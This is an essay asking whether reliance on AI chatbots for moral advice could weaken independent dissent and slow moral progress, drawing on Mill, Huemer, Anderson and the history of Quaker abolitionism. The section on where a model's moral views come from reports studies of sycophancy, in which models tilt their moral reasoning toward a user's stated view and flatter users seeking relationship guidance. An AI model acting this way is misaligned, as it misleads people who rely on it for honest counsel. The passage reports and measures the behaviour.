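# Independent moral dissent, moral progress and reliance on AI for ethical advice

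## The argument and the ideas it uses

Moral dissent is the open rejection of a moral view or practice that most of one's society accepts. Small groups of dissenters were the earliest advocates of several famous reforms, including the abolition of slavery, and this history has led to a worry about artificial intelligence. Many people now get answers to ethical questions from chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to reply to almost any question). If those people come to rely on the answers, fewer of them may work out a view that differs from what nearly everyone around them believes. A society with too few such people might improve its morals more slowly, or not at all.

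A shopkeeper in Philadelphia in the 1730s might have begun to doubt that anyone should own slaves, even though some of her neighbours and respected members of her Quaker meeting did. If she could have consulted an adviser that had absorbed everything then in print, it would have drawn mostly on material that treated slavery as an ordinary fact of life. Statutes regulated it, sermons reconciled it with Scripture, and newspaper notices offered people for sale, while a few pamphlets attacked it. An adviser that summarised this material honestly would have told her that slavery was lawful, that most learned and pious people accepted it, that masters owed their slaves decent treatment, and that a handful of critics objected to slavery altogether. This summary would have been accurate as a report of opinion, and it might well have reassured her.

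The trouble, if there is any, is that she then doesn't lie awake over the question, ask an enslaved man what he thinks of it, or start an argument at meeting. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who actually denounced slaveholders in and around the city in that decade, had no such adviser to settle his mind.

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Major moral reforms began with minorities who rejected the consensus.
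2. Those minorities had to reason apart from it.
3. Consulting AI on ethical questions makes such reasoning rarer or weaker.
4. Nothing else makes up the loss.

Therefore, reliance on AI slows or stops moral progress.

The argument needs all these premises. Even if dissenters started the campaign against slavery, they may have taken their view ready-made from a sect or a book, in which case premise 2 is false or at least overstated. Even if people who consult AI reason less for themselves, premise 4 fails if the few who never consult it are enough to keep new moral ideas coming, or if AI systems produce such ideas on their own. The conclusion could be that reliance on AI stops moral progress, or only that it slows it. The stronger version requires showing that dissent ends or never again persuades anyone, while a decrease in dissent might be enough to support the weaker one. Slower progress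 would still be serious, since a thirty-year delay in abolition would have meant another generation in slavery.

The argument is about practices that most people now accept but later generations may condemn, though there is no agreed list of them. It can hold even if an AI system's answers are acceptable by the standards of its own time, as is a chatbot's answer today that slavery was monstrous.

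### Moral progress and moral exploration

Moral progress is an improvement in a society's moral beliefs or practices. People who disagree about the nature of ethics can both use the term. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, slavery was already wrong when almost everybody approved of it, and progress means getting closer to the truth. Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of human attitudes. They can still call abolition progress, for instance because it brought people's conduct into line with values they already professed, or because people would have endorsed it if they had known more about what slavery was like for the enslaved. The argument about AI works on either view, since a realist can describe the loss as a failure to discover a moral truth and an anti-realist can describe it as a society's failure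 to correct itself. Crude relativism, on which "right" just means whatever one's society currently approves, can't accommodate the argument. It implies that Lay was mistaken by definition and that the society that later agreed with him was no better than his own.

Dissenters do not cause every change in morals. *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions*, a 2022 review by Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues, describes the philosopher Robert Baker's distinction between moral revolution, reform and drift. A revolution replaces one moral outlook with another that is incompatible with it, a reform is a change within an existing outlook, and drift is large moral change that nobody intended. For Baker, revolutions and reforms both involve dissidents who intend to change their community's sense of morality. Other philosophers in the review don't make this a requirement. Cecilie Eriksen argues that some revolutionary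 changes are unintentional, and Kwame Anthony Appiah does not present his examples, such as the end of duelling and of foot-binding, as anyone's plan.

On Baker's definitions, it is close to true by stipulation that reforms involve dissenters, and we couldn't learn from this how much moral improvement comes from drift. Premise 1 therefore has content only if it is about large moral improvements in general, however they came about.

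Moral exploration is the search by a society's members for moral views and ways of living that the society hasn't yet accepted. Most of it fails. The century that produced organised opposition to slavery also produced the Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy of all its members and has nearly died out. The argument assumes that a society can't tell in advance which departures from the consensus will be improvements, and therefore needs many of them. It doesn't assume that dissenters are usually right, or that a given dissenter deserves to win. Hindsight can obscure how often dissent fails, because people disproportionately remember the dissenters whose views prevailed.

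### Two senses of independence

"Independent thinking" can mean that a person reached a view on her own, or that her view differs from the majority's. Premise 2 is about the first sense, in which a person reaches a moral judgement from her own experience and reflection rather than by adopting the prevailing answer, even if she ends up agreeing with everyone else.

The Philadelphia shopkeeper might think about slavery for a year and conclude that it is wrong. Her view is then independent in both senses. Her brother might think just as hard and conclude that slavery is permissible, which makes him an independent reasoner who agrees with the majority. Her apprentice might oppose slavery only because his father always did, so he differs from the majority without having reasoned about it. If the shopkeeper tells nobody her conclusion, she has reasoned independently but still isn't a dissenter,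 because dissent has to be open.

The two senses call for different evidence. Counting the distinct opinions people hold after using a chatbot can show whether they have become more alike, but not how they reached those opinions. The apprentice's case also shows why premise 2 is a stronger claim than premise 1. A movement could consist largely of people like him, who picked up an unpopular view from those close to them, as long as someone before them had worked it out.

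Moral deference, the purest opposite of independent reasoning, means accepting a moral judgement because of who or what gave it, without grasping the reasons for it. The shopkeeper defers if she drops her doubts because the adviser is much better read. If she asks it for the best arguments on each side, finds the scriptural ones weak and comes away more troubled, she has consulted it without deferring. Premise 3 is much more plausible for deference than for consultation in general. People have long deferred to the moral judgements of priests and parents, but those judgements came from many people and often conflicted, whereas a handful of AI systems now serve a very large number of people.

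### Where a language model's moral views come from

A model's "moral views" are its tendencies to give some moral answers rather than others, whether or not it believes anything. These tendencies have three main sources.

The first is the training text. A developer feeds the program an enormous body of writing, and the program repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a word, compares its prediction with the actual text, and adjusts its internal numbers to improve. Nobody enters a moral code at this stage, but to predict sermons well, the program has to pick up the claims common in them, so moral assumptions that are common in the text are likely to appear in its output. The program can still produce rare views. One trained on the Philadelphia library could probably write a passable attack on slavery if someone asked for it, but it might not offer one to someone who only asked what to think.

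Next comes preference training, in which human or AI raters compare answers to the same question and the developer adjusts the model to make the kind they prefer more likely. The raters' morals and tastes therefore influence the model. If the raters had come from slaveholding households, they would presumably have marked down any answer that called them thieves of men. Raters may also like to hear that they are right, which is one reason to expect sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user.

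Sycophancy complicates the Philadelphia story, because a sycophantic adviser would echo the shopkeeper's doubts as well as the town's opinion. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, using 48,000 simulated conversations built from 200 moral dilemmas. In some of them, the simulated user said early on whether she thought she should take the action in question. Across four leading models, stating a view had a modest effect, moving the models' reasoning towards it by up to 6.5 per cent on average. Swapping the order in which the user raised the considerations for and against changed the verdict in 13 to 22 per cent of cases, so the answers were also unstable for reasons unrelated to flattery. On this evidence, a shopkeeper who opened with "I think I should free him" would get a slightly more sympathetic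 answer than one who asked neutrally.

The remaining source is the developer's written principles. Some companies write down how they want their models to behave and then train the models to follow that document. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an example. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had found sycophantic behaviour in 9 per cent of conversations where people sought personal guidance, and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. Its researchers wrote artificial relationship scenarios based on the ways users push back, had Claude produce two responses to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade how well the responses matched the company's written "constitution". The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor, but Anthropic does not credit the whole drop to this training because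 much else changes between models.

The adviser in the Philadelphia case has only the first source, the text. Real chatbots have all three, and the other two can lead to different answers than the text alone would. An abolitionist developer could have trained the adviser to argue against slavery to everyone who asked, and a slaveholding developer could have trained it never to raise the subject. A model's moral answers therefore depend a good deal on the judgement of a small number of people at a few companies, and are not simply an average of what people have written.

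Models also influence the text from which later models learn. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to people, and then learn again from the people they have influenced. Users who treat the model as an outside authority end up counting their own opinions twice. In Philadelphia, the readers whom the adviser reassured would write the next decade's sermons, and the next adviser would learn from those. Qiu, He and colleagues fear that this loop could end in lock-in, in which a set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent while its rivals dwindle or disappear. They give slavery as one example of a harmful belief on which a population might converge. More exactly, value lock-in occurs when one set of values is dominant and so entrenched that it is no longer open to correction. Approval of slavery in the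 1730s was dominant but not locked in, since later events proved that it was still open to correction.

### How many people ask chatbots for moral advice

Surveys rarely ask about moral advice specifically. They ask about personal advice or emotional support, which include moral questions, such as whether to leave a husband or report a colleague, but also many questions that aren't moral.

An Opinium poll of 2,000 British adults for the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, found that 21 per cent use chatbots for personal guidance, including 42 per cent of Generation Z adults. More than half of those who had sought such advice found it more helpful than advice from friends and family, according to Christian Daily International's November 2026 report on the poll, *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026)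 reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 British adults that came slightly closer to asking about ethics. Among people who used chatbots at least weekly, 31 per cent went to them for personal and emotional support, including help with important decisions. A quarter had "deep and meaningful conversations" with them, a category for which the questionnaire gave religion and morality as examples, but also politics and music.

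American figures look lower, partly because the questions differ. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that one in ten US adults uses chatbots for emotional support, while 42 per cent use them to search for information. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) classed 27 per cent of online US adults as users of AI for social or emotional purposes. Of that group, 26 per cent had used it to explore spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs. That is about 7 per cent of online adults, a minimum because it leaves out people who use chatbots only for other purposes.

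Records of AI conversations suggest that explicit requests for ethical guidance are a small share of use. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and found that roughly 6 per cent sought personal guidance. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76 per cent of these. Ethics was a separate category outside the top four, so its share must be below the 11 per cent that went to money, or fewer than seven in every thousand of all conversations sampled. The true number of moral questions is surely higher, because Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. A question about whether to forgive an unfaithful wife, for example, would probably count under relationships. Anthropic also left out requests for opinions in general terms, such as "is it wrong to eat meat?", though moral reform might depend on questions of this kind.

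It is harder to say how much any of this displaces people's own thinking. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found in a May 2026 survey that 39 per cent of American users felt they were growing too dependent on language models for answers instead of thinking for themselves. But the question covered answers of every kind, and whether people feel dependent doesn't show how they reason about right and wrong.

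Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, asked 695 US adults directly how often they seek moral advice from a chatbot, from "never" to "once a day or more", and looked for what correlated with asking often. People who saw chatbots as trusted moral authorities asked more, as one would expect if some of them are deferring. But in both of the paper's studies, people who often asked a chatbot also tended to seek moral advice from many other non-religious sources. These correlations come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether people ask a chatbot instead of a friend or in addition to one. They do suggest that frequent askers tend to be people who already discussed their moral problems with others, and who might often have asked someone else if they hadn't asked a chatbot.

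## The view that moral reform begins with independent dissenters

The idea that moral reforms begin with minorities who reason independently of the consensus is much older than AI. Its best-known defence is *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Later writers have described how a few dissenters could change a whole society, and have argued that such dissenters are still needed today.

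### Mill on unpopular opinions and experiments in living

In the second chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that a society should never silence an opinion, even if only one person holds it. If the opinion is true, silencing it keeps everyone else in error. People who suppress it because they are sure it is false treat their own certainty as proof, yet people in every age have been certain of things that later generations found absurd. More often, Mill thinks, the accepted view and its rival each contain part of the truth, so a society that suppresses the rival loses the part it supplies. Even a wholly false opinion does some good, because people who never have to defend a true belief come to hold it as a prejudice and may forget what it means. As an example of this lost meaning, he describes Christians who sincerely profess that the poor are blessed but follow the customs of their class.

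The point about certainty matters most for moral reform. Mill illustrates it with the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, who he thought had as good a claim as anyone to be the wisest and kindest man of his time. Marcus authorised the persecution of Christians because he sincerely believed that their religion would dissolve society. Mill concludes that anyone less wise than Marcus should hesitate to assume that something must be true because he and most people believe it.

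Mill also thought people must hear an unpopular view from those who believe it and will argue for it as hard as they can. Hearing it from their own teachers, who present it along with a refutation, isn't enough. Where an important truth has no opponents left, he wanted people to imagine some instead and give them the best arguments a devil's advocate could invent.

Few people in Mill's England went to prison for their opinions. Mill thought social stigma did more damage than the law, because people who depended on others for their living kept unpopular views to themselves. He thought the worst harm fell on people who were not heretics but were afraid to follow a train of thought in case it led to an improper conclusion.

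The third chapter extends the argument to ways of living. Mill admits that very few people try "experiments of living" that would improve on existing practice if others copied them, but he thinks improvement comes from those few. Since it takes time to find out which new practices deserve to become customs, he argues that a society should leave room for many of them. He also compares moral judgement to a muscle, because a person who does something only because it is customary gets no practice in telling what is best. This comparison is the part of Mill's argument most relevant to AI advice, since people can get out of practice at judging even when no one forbids them to think.

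Mill's historical claims are weaker than his philosophical argument. He traces every improvement in European minds and institutions to three periods of intellectual ferment, and he blames custom for what he took to be thousands of years of stagnation in China. Few historians would now accept either claim. Mill gives good reasons to think a society may lose something valuable by silencing dissent, but he doesn't show that most reforms came from dissenters.

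### The case for undiscovered moral mistakes

Moral dissent is useful mainly when a society still has moral mistakes to correct. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that ours probably does. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility. Almost every past society committed such wrongs while thinking well of itself. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people. Hundreds of generations have believed that they had the right values, so it would be surprising if ours were the first to be correct.

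Williams's second argument is based on probability. Suppose we are 95 per cent confident, for each of 15 present practices, that it isn't a catastrophe. The practices might include legal abortion, mass imprisonment and our neglect of the world's poor. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 per cent, so there is probably at least one catastrophe among the practices.

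This result depends heavily on how the possible mistakes are related. The chance of a catastrophe is only 5 per cent if a single flaw in our thinking would make us wrong about all 15 practices or none, but 75 per cent if we could be making at most one of the mistakes. Williams points out that some of them exclude each other, since a country can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently, and he suspects that a full list would have far more than 15 entries. Nobody knows the right figure, but even a 5 per cent chance that we are doing something comparable to slavery would justify a good deal of effort to find out.

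The argument from history is stronger because it doesn't depend on these numbers. Williams's parents grew up in an America that had newspapers and elections but still took racial segregation for granted. Their experience suggests some caution about an objection a critic could raise, that a free press and universal suffrage ought to expose mistakes in modern societies faster than anything the Romans had.

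Williams wants a society in which new ideas can arise, good ones stand out from bad ones, and the good ones spread. He doesn't say that the ideas have to come from lone dissenters. In one of his examples, saving dolphins takes a philosopher who knows that conscious beings deserve protection, a scientist who knows that dolphins are conscious, an engineer who can design a harmless net, and someone who can persuade the fishermen. His arguments support the need for moral exploration but don't establish who should do it.

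### How a few people could shift a whole society

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer proposes a five-step explanation of why so many societies have moved, over centuries, towards what he calls liberal values: the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to needless violence and coercion.

1. Culture, emotion and evolved bias strongly influence people's moral beliefs, so a society can start out badly wrong.
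2. Some people are less biased than others, and at any time a few of them notice some of their society's mistakes.
3. These few rarely see the whole truth. It is much easier to take a small departure from local norms seriously than a large one, so they usually arrive at a view that is only somewhat better than their neighbours'.
4. They campaign for this view and are often effective, because they tend to reason better than their opponents and to hold more influential positions.
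5. The next generation starts from the new norm, and its own dissenters can see a little further.

Huemer's example is John Locke, whose *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) argued against persecuting people for their religion. Locke excluded atheists because he thought promises and oaths could not bind them. Huemer says that once toleration for believers had become normal, people could see that atheists should have it too.

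This account does not require anyone to be a moral genius. Culture and genes could determine almost everything that almost everyone believes, as long as a few people think slightly independently of them. If Huemer is right, a society could lose most of its independent reasoners and still improve, though psychologists' experiments on minority influence suggest that a dissenter's chances of persuading others depend partly on having allies. With no independent reasoners, the process would stop at step 2.

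Huemer stresses how well dissenters reason, whereas William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, stresses their courage. He writes in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that moral progress needs "morally motivated heretics" who can endure ridicule, a passage quoted in Schliesser's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022). He also wants what he calls a morally exploratory world, one that keeps its options open and so avoids value lock-in. *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a review in the magazine Reason, lists some of the conditions he favours, including free speech, fairly free migration so that people can leave worse societies for better ones, and experiments such as charter cities, which have their own special laws.

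MacAskill credits Mill with the idea of a marketplace in which the best ideas win. Schliesser calls this a misreading, and *On Liberty* supports him. Mill described the belief that truth always triumphs over persecution as a pleasant falsehood, and he listed heresies that persecutors had stamped out. He thought a true opinion's only advantage was that people would keep rediscovering it over the ages until it appeared at a time when it could survive. If the best ideas don't win automatically, a society needs a way to tell good ideas from bad ones as well as a good supply of dissent.

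### Quaker opposition to slavery, 1688 to 1787

Other Quakers had attacked slavery before Benjamin Lay, MacAskill's model heretic. In 1688 four settlers at Germantown, near Philadelphia, wrote a protest against it. Their local meeting passed the protest up, and it eventually reached the Yearly Meeting, the annual assembly that governed the region's Quakers, which declined to act. In 1729 Ralph Sandiford published an attack on slaveholding without the permission of the Quaker overseers. Other Quakers harassed him until he had a nervous breakdown, and he died in 1733.

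*Celebrating Benjamin Lay (died on this day 265 years ago)* (2024), which compiles material from several histories, traces Lay's opposition to slavery to his time in Barbados. Lay had been a shepherd, a glover's apprentice and a sailor before he and his wife Sarah, a Quaker minister, opened a shop on the island in 1718. Early on, he whipped several enslaved people who were starving and had stolen food from him. He was then overcome with guilt and made friends among the enslaved. One of them, a barrel maker whose owner whipped his slaves every Monday morning, killed himself one Sunday evening to escape the whipping. The Lays began inviting enslaved people to their house for food and prayer, partly on Sarah's initiative. They left after a year and a half, by which time the island's rulers were preparing to banish them.

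In 1732 the couple moved to Philadelphia, where Lay befriended Sandiford. After Sandiford died, Lay's protests grew more disruptive. He once kept a slaveholding neighbour's six-year-old son at his house all day, then told the frantic parents that they now knew how the parents of the girl they held in slavery felt. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The “Quaker Comet” Was the Greatest Abolitionist You’ve Never Heard Of*, he walked into the Yearly Meeting at Burlington, New Jersey, on 19 September 1738 with a military uniform and a sword hidden under his coat. He told the slaveholders there that they might as well stab the people they enslaved through the heart. Then he ran his sword through a hollow book containing a bladder of red berry juice and spattered the people around him.

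In the same year, Benjamin Franklin printed Lay's book against slavery, and the Yearly Meeting formally disowned Lay. The Meeting claimed that he had never truly been a Quaker, according to Bryn Mawr College's *Benjamin Lay*.

John Woolman, a tailor from New Jersey, took a gentler approach. As a young man he wrote a bill of sale for an enslaved woman at his employer's request. This troubled him, and he later refused to write such documents. He published *Some Considerations on the Keeping of Negroes* in 1754 and spent years visiting Quaker slaveholders at home to reason with them. In 1758 the Yearly Meeting agreed to discipline members who bought or sold slaves. Lay heard the news before he died the following February. The meeting did not ban slaveholding itself until 1776, when few of its leaders still owned slaves. An estimated 70 per cent of its leaders were slaveholders between 1681 and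 1705, compared with 10 per cent between 1754 and 1780.

Anthony Benezet, a friend of Lay's who taught black pupils in Philadelphia, did much to bring the cause to Britain. He collected travellers' reports on West Africa and the slave trade into books. One of these, *Some Historical Account of Guinea* (1771), reached Thomas Clarkson in 1785, when he was looking for material for a Cambridge essay competition on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. Clarkson won, and couldn't put the subject out of his mind. In May 1787 he and eleven other men, nine of them Quakers, founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade. Wyman-McCarthy describes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* how, within a few years, petitions were flooding Parliament and people across the country were refusing to buy slave-grown sugar. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and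 in 1833 voted to end slavery in most of the empire.

Lay drew on many other people's ideas. The Quakers gave him the belief that God regards all people equally. Schliesser adds that Lay greatly admired Thomas Tryon, a seventeenth-century English writer, and modelled his behaviour on the ancient Cynics, whom he knew from a history of philosophy. The full title of Lay's book, *All Slave-Keepers that Keep the Innocent in Bondage*, mentions that many Quakers had been testifying against slavery for years. Lay still reasoned independently. He had seen slavery and taken part in its cruelties, and he reached a judgement that most leading Quakers around him rejected. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) points out that conscience plays a role in Lay's book, although he knew that hypocrites appealed to conscience too.

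Woolman drew on the Bible and on his own unease over the bill of sale. Clarkson got his facts from Benezet but thought about them for himself. Premise 2 therefore holds for these men if reasoning apart from the consensus can include help from books, allies and victims, but not if it means reasoning alone. Lay learned some of what moved him, such as the barrel maker's death, from people he knew, and no summary of printed opinion would have contained it.

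Lay's influence is harder to judge. The ruling of 1758 came twenty years after his protest at Burlington, and a younger generation of Quakers might have turned against slavery without him. Quaker Theology's *The Fearless Benjamin Lay*, a review of a biography by Marcus Rediker, observes that all of Lay's biographers have highlighted the dramatic stories, and these make it easy to overrate him. Historians such as Christopher Brown also doubt that Britain lacked moral insight. In Wyman-McCarthy's summary, Brown holds that most eighteenth-century Britons already sensed that slavery was wrong but did nothing.

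The story fits Huemer's mechanism only in part. Lay's views were much more than a small step away from his neighbours'. He rejected slavery outright, opposed the death penalty, refused to eat meat, and made his own clothes to avoid anything slaves had produced. Institutions did move gradually, from a rule against trading slaves in 1758 to a rule against owning them in 1776, and from the end of the British trade in 1807 to the act of 1833. Huemer's third step may therefore be a better description of what societies will accept than of what dissenters believe. Lay also didn't hold an influential position, and the overseers who condemned his book were mostly or entirely slaveholders.

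### Bentham and Wollstonecraft

In about 1785 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that sex between men, which English law punished with death, should not be a crime. He wrote it without the support of any sect or movement. Bentham applied his principle of utility, under which a law is good or bad according to the pleasure and pain it causes, and concluded that the act gave pleasure to those who chose it and harmed nobody else. He rejected the usual objections, such as that it weakened men or reduced the population. He also drew on Greek and Roman history, in which many admired soldiers and statesmen had male lovers.

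Bentham didn't publish the essay. In his notes he wrote that anyone who discussed the subject without seeming enraged had already condemned himself, the kind of stigma Mill later described. The essay first appeared in full in 1978, eleven years after Parliament decriminalised sex between men in England and Wales. Bentham's reasoning was highly independent, but he kept his conclusion to himself, so he was never a dissenter on this question and other people had to work it out again.

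Mary Wollstonecraft did publish her views, in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792). She argued that women seemed less rational than men because they had a worse education, and that they should be able to study and earn a living as men did. She had more allies than Bentham. She attended the chapel of Richard Price, a minister who defended the French Revolution, and she admired Catharine Macaulay, who had argued two years earlier for educating boys and girls alike. She also drew on her experience as a schoolteacher and governess, and as a girl who had tried to protect her mother from a violent father.

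Much of her book extends to women the rights that radicals in her circle already claimed for men. She therefore fits Huemer's account of small steps better than Lay does. She suggested only in passing that women should have representatives in government, and she expected readers to laugh. Some British women got the vote in 1918.

Among these people, the one who came closest to reasoning alone had the least effect on events. But this pattern comes from a handful of cases, and most of these people are famous because their side eventually won.

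### Failed dissent and the need for a filter

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel objects to Huemer that intellectuals may reject accepted norms in every direction, good and bad, simply because questioning norms is part of their role. Later generations would then remember the ones they agree with and forget the ones who wanted forced religious conversion or more colonies. Schwitzgebel grants that educated people have often read and travelled more widely, and so have met moral views unlike their own. But people in elite professions also tend to benefit from existing arrangements, so it would be surprising if they were especially eager to overturn them.

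Eugenics, the project of improving the human stock by controlling who has children, was also a reform. Francis Galton, the English scientist who named it in 1883, had to argue against the ordinary moral opinion of his day. Many of its later supporters were well-educated progressives who thought religion and sentiment were blinding their opponents. In 1907 Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law, and American states went on to sterilise more than 60,000 people. To an observer in 1900, a eugenicist and a campaigner for women's votes could both have looked like the reformers in Huemer's fourth step.

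Huemer's partial answer is that the changes in moral opinion share a direction. Attitudes to slavery, torture, war, women's suffrage and colonial rule have all moved towards equal respect for persons, over centuries and in most of the world. Random departures from the norm wouldn't have produced that pattern by themselves. But the historical record would look the same if dissenters had proposed changes in every direction and the public had mostly adopted the liberal ones. The shared direction is therefore evidence that something selected among the ideas, but it doesn't show that the dissenters had more moral insight than anyone else. Calling this direction progress may also be circular, because the people who do so are judging the changes by values they acquired from them.

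A hypothetical example shows how much depends on sorting good ideas from bad. Suppose that dissenters propose 1,000 moral ideas, of which 20 would be improvements. Their society adopts half of the good ideas and rejects 95 per cent of the bad ones. It ends up with 10 good reforms and 49 bad ones, so about five in six of its reforms are mistakes. The table varies the other figures but keeps the share of improvements at 2 per cent and the share of those adopted at half.

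| Ideas proposed | Share of bad ideas adopted | Good reforms | Bad reforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 10 | 49 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 20 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10 | about 5 |
| 500 | 0.5% | 5 | about 2 |
| 0 | any | 0 | 0 |

Doubling dissent doubles both the good reforms and the bad ones. For good reforms to outnumber bad ones, this society would have to adopt no more than about 1 per cent of the bad ideas. Dissent produces progress only if the society has a good filter, meaning a way to tell improvements from mistakes before acting on them. Open argument, small-scale trials and objections from the people a reform would harm can all serve as filters. In the case of eugenics, those people's objections carried little weight. Many of the people the states sterilised were inmates of asylums and prisons.

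Counting reforms leaves out how much each one matters. A single major reform such as abolition, or a single disaster, could outweigh dozens of minor changes in the other direction. The count also leaves out the chance to undo mistakes. Suppose that each generation repeals 80 per cent of the bad reforms it inherits and, by misjudgement, 10 per cent of the good ones. The 49 bad reforms fall to about 10 after one generation and 2 after the next, while the 10 good ones fall only to 9 and then about 8. A society that is poor at filtering reforms can therefore still end up with more good ones than bad if it keeps revising its decisions.

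This is a reason to take seriously Williams's advice to keep laws easy to change, for instance by giving them expiry dates. His example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861. If enough states had ratified it, the federal government would have lost the power to abolish slavery, and it was written to block any later change on the matter. Revision has limits, though, since repealing a sterilisation law does nothing for the people the state has already sterilised.

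Defenders of dissent can reply that reform requires people to propose ideas as well as a filter to select among them. The last row of the table shows the extreme case, where nobody proposes anything and even perfect judgement yields no reform. The row above it is more realistic. If a society with a good filter loses half of its dissent, it loses half of its improvements and gains little, because it was already rejecting nearly all the bad ideas. With a bad filter, the same loss might do more good than harm, because the society would also adopt fewer bad ideas.

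The table also counts each idea once, whereas Mill thought that a true opinion might have to appear many times before it survived. The Quakers of the Philadelphia region heard the case against slavery from the Germantown settlers in 1688, from Sandiford in 1729, from Lay in 1738 and from Woolman in 1754, and they acted in 1758. None of the later critics was the first to say that slavery was wrong. But if only one of them had appeared in those seventy years, it might have been Sandiford, who made his case almost thirty years before the Quakers acted.

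## The view that moral reform comes from collective struggle and changed conditions

On a rival account of moral reform, much of the credit belongs to oppressed people who resisted, and to political and economic changes that made others more willing to listen. Nearly all the Quaker campaigners against slavery were free, but while Lay and Woolman reproached slaveholders, enslaved people throughout the Americas ran away, broke tools and sometimes took up arms. If this account is right, lone reasoners matter less than Mill and Huemer supposed, and a society might lose many of them without much harm.

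### Power and moral reasoning

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks the rules of right and wrong are those that everyone living under them could accept. In the podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (Prindle Institute for Ethics, 2018), she argues that nobody can discover such rules just by thinking, because what other people can accept is partly a question of fact.

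Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* sets out Anderson's explanation of why power makes the problem worse. People who can force their wishes on others without having to answer for it find it very hard to tell what they want from what is right. They may sincerely accept a moral principle that stands in their way, but they distort the facts so that it no longer seems to apply, often without noticing.

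Anderson's example is Nicolas de Condorcet, a French Enlightenment thinker who sincerely opposed slavery as a violation of universal human rights. But he imagined that people freed all at once would form mobs and take revenge, and that the plantation economy would collapse, so he proposed keeping most of them enslaved for decades more. He also thought their masters could teach them to use freedom responsibly, despite the rapes and murders. By contrast, he wanted women to have their rights immediately. Condorcet reasoned independently, but he was still badly wrong about people who had no say in his conclusions.

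In Anderson's view, abstract argument did even less to move American slaveholders. They accepted the Golden Rule, that we should treat others as we would want to be treated, but disputed what it required. A master could decide that he owed his slaves the kindness he would want in their place, and still keep them as slaves. Many white abolitionists also shared the slaveholders' belief in the authority of the Bible, in which Abraham owns slaves.

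Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that their slaves were happier than the "wage slaves" of the North. Anderson told the Prindle Institute for Ethics that the enslaved refuted this by escaping north in a steady stream, while no stream of free workers went south to become slaves. This was excellent evidence, but slaveholders could explain it away. In 1851, for example, the physician Samuel Cartwright classified the urge to run away as a disease.

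Anderson therefore puts more faith in what she calls contention, in which people make claims against others and back them with action. It includes argument, but also petitions, strikes, boycotts, sabotage and escape. Contention disrupts everyday life, so the powerful can't ignore their critics. It also gives the powerful information. When enslaved people in the French Caribbean and the American South resisted, Tam reports, the authorities had to notice how masters abused them, and conceded some rights, such as free Saturday afternoons. Black soldiers showed by fighting that they were fit for freedom. Black abolitionists corrected their white allies, who tended to ask for pity and protection when the enslaved wanted full legal and political rights.

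The slave trader John Newton is an example of how little private reflection might do without such pressure. According to *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a University of Bath blog post about one of Anderson's lectures, he was deeply religious but had no scruples about the trade. He looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists began to challenge it seriously.

In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) extends the argument to the years after emancipation, when Haiti, Jamaica and the United States had to work out how to run an economy without slaves. Freed people often preferred growing their own food to working long hours for a planter. White observers called this laziness, though they admired white men who wanted to be their own boss. The freed people kept contesting the terms of their work, and Anderson concludes that they won more freedom than many white abolitionists'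 arguments would have given them.

This history also gives Anderson a reply to the worry that it is circular to call liberal change progress. Anderson (2023) argues in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* that we can judge a change by the process that produced it. If a society reduced its biases, or tried a new way of living and learned from the results, we have some reason to trust the outcome. This partly answers the worry, but people who disagree about a moral question often also disagree about who is biased.

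Anderson's account also offers the kind of test that was missing in the case of eugenics. In *Interview by Simon Cushing*, Anderson (2014) grants that social movements are not inherently progressive, and suggests asking whether a movement corrects the moral biases of the powerful. Eugenics fails this test badly because it gave those biases the force of law. The test is harder to apply when each side in a dispute claims to be the weaker one.

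Moody-Adams, in *Making Space for Justice*, calls progressive social movements, from nineteenth-century abolitionism to #MeToo, "wellsprings of constructive moral inquiry". On this view, members of a movement find things out together, as well as pressing for ideas that philosophers have supplied. In 1975 a group of women in Ithaca, New York, compared what men had done to them at work, saw a pattern, and named it "sexual harassment". Alone, each of them might have kept seeing her own case as bad luck.

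### A consensus that left out the enslaved

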